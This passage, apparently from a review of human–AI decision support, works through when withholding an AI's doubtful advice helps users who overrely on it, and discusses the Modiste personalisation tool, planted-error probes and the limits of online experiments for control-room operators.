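Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Everyone decides correctly 95% of the time when the advice is right and 50% of the time when there is none. When the advice is wrong, overreliers decide correctly 5% of the time and non-overreliers 45%. The table shows how hiding doubtful advice would change the number of correct decisions.

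| Advice hidden | Overreliers | Non-overreliers |
|--|--|--|
| All 20 wrong, no right | +9 | +1 |
| 15 wrong, 5 right | +4.5 | −1.5 |
| 15 wrong, 20 right | −2.3 | −8.3 |

If an AI system can always detect its own errors, hiding doubtful advice helps everyone, and one rule is enough for all users. Hiding advice helps nobody if that detection is often wrong. Personalising is useful between these extremes, where hiding doubtful advice helps users who rely too much on the AI but harms the rest.

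The benefit of tailoring advice to the user depends on classifying people correctly. If there are as many overreliers as other users, hiding doubtful advice from everyone gains an average of 1.5 correct decisions per person. Hiding it only from people labelled as overreliers gains 2.0 if 92% of the labels are right, but only about 1.25 if two-thirds are, in which case the organisation would do better to hide it from everyone.

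*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* describes Modiste, a tool that uses no fixed labels. It starts with no information about a person and learns from their decisions which support to offer. The paper also examines which patterns of expertise make this better than using one policy for everyone. Personalising should be most useful when people have different weaknesses, for instance if one operator misjudges boats and another aircraft. The adaptive automation in the air defence research needed no labels either.

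In a real job, a probe question with a planted error could do harm if nobody corrects the error in time, and operators who discover the practice may start to doubt good advice. Airport screeners already see planted test images, but a doctor would know that a patient was fake. Probes would be safer in a simulator, though people may rely on advice differently there. Buçinca and colleagues warn that employers could use records of skill or motivation to treat workers unfairly, and argue that users should decide what a system tracks.

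The tasks were also unlike an operator's job. Participants recruited online solved one puzzle at a time, with all the information on the screen and advice that they could check. An operator supervising several vehicles may have no time to check advice, and loses track of other events while trying. Withholding advice could then add to the work of someone who is already overloaded. Before control rooms adopt personalised advice, an experiment with trained operators should compare it with the best single rule for everyone, using a realistic uncertainty signal and real deadlines. Testing the operators' working memory and attention control beforehand would also show whether those who rely too much on advice are the ones who score low.
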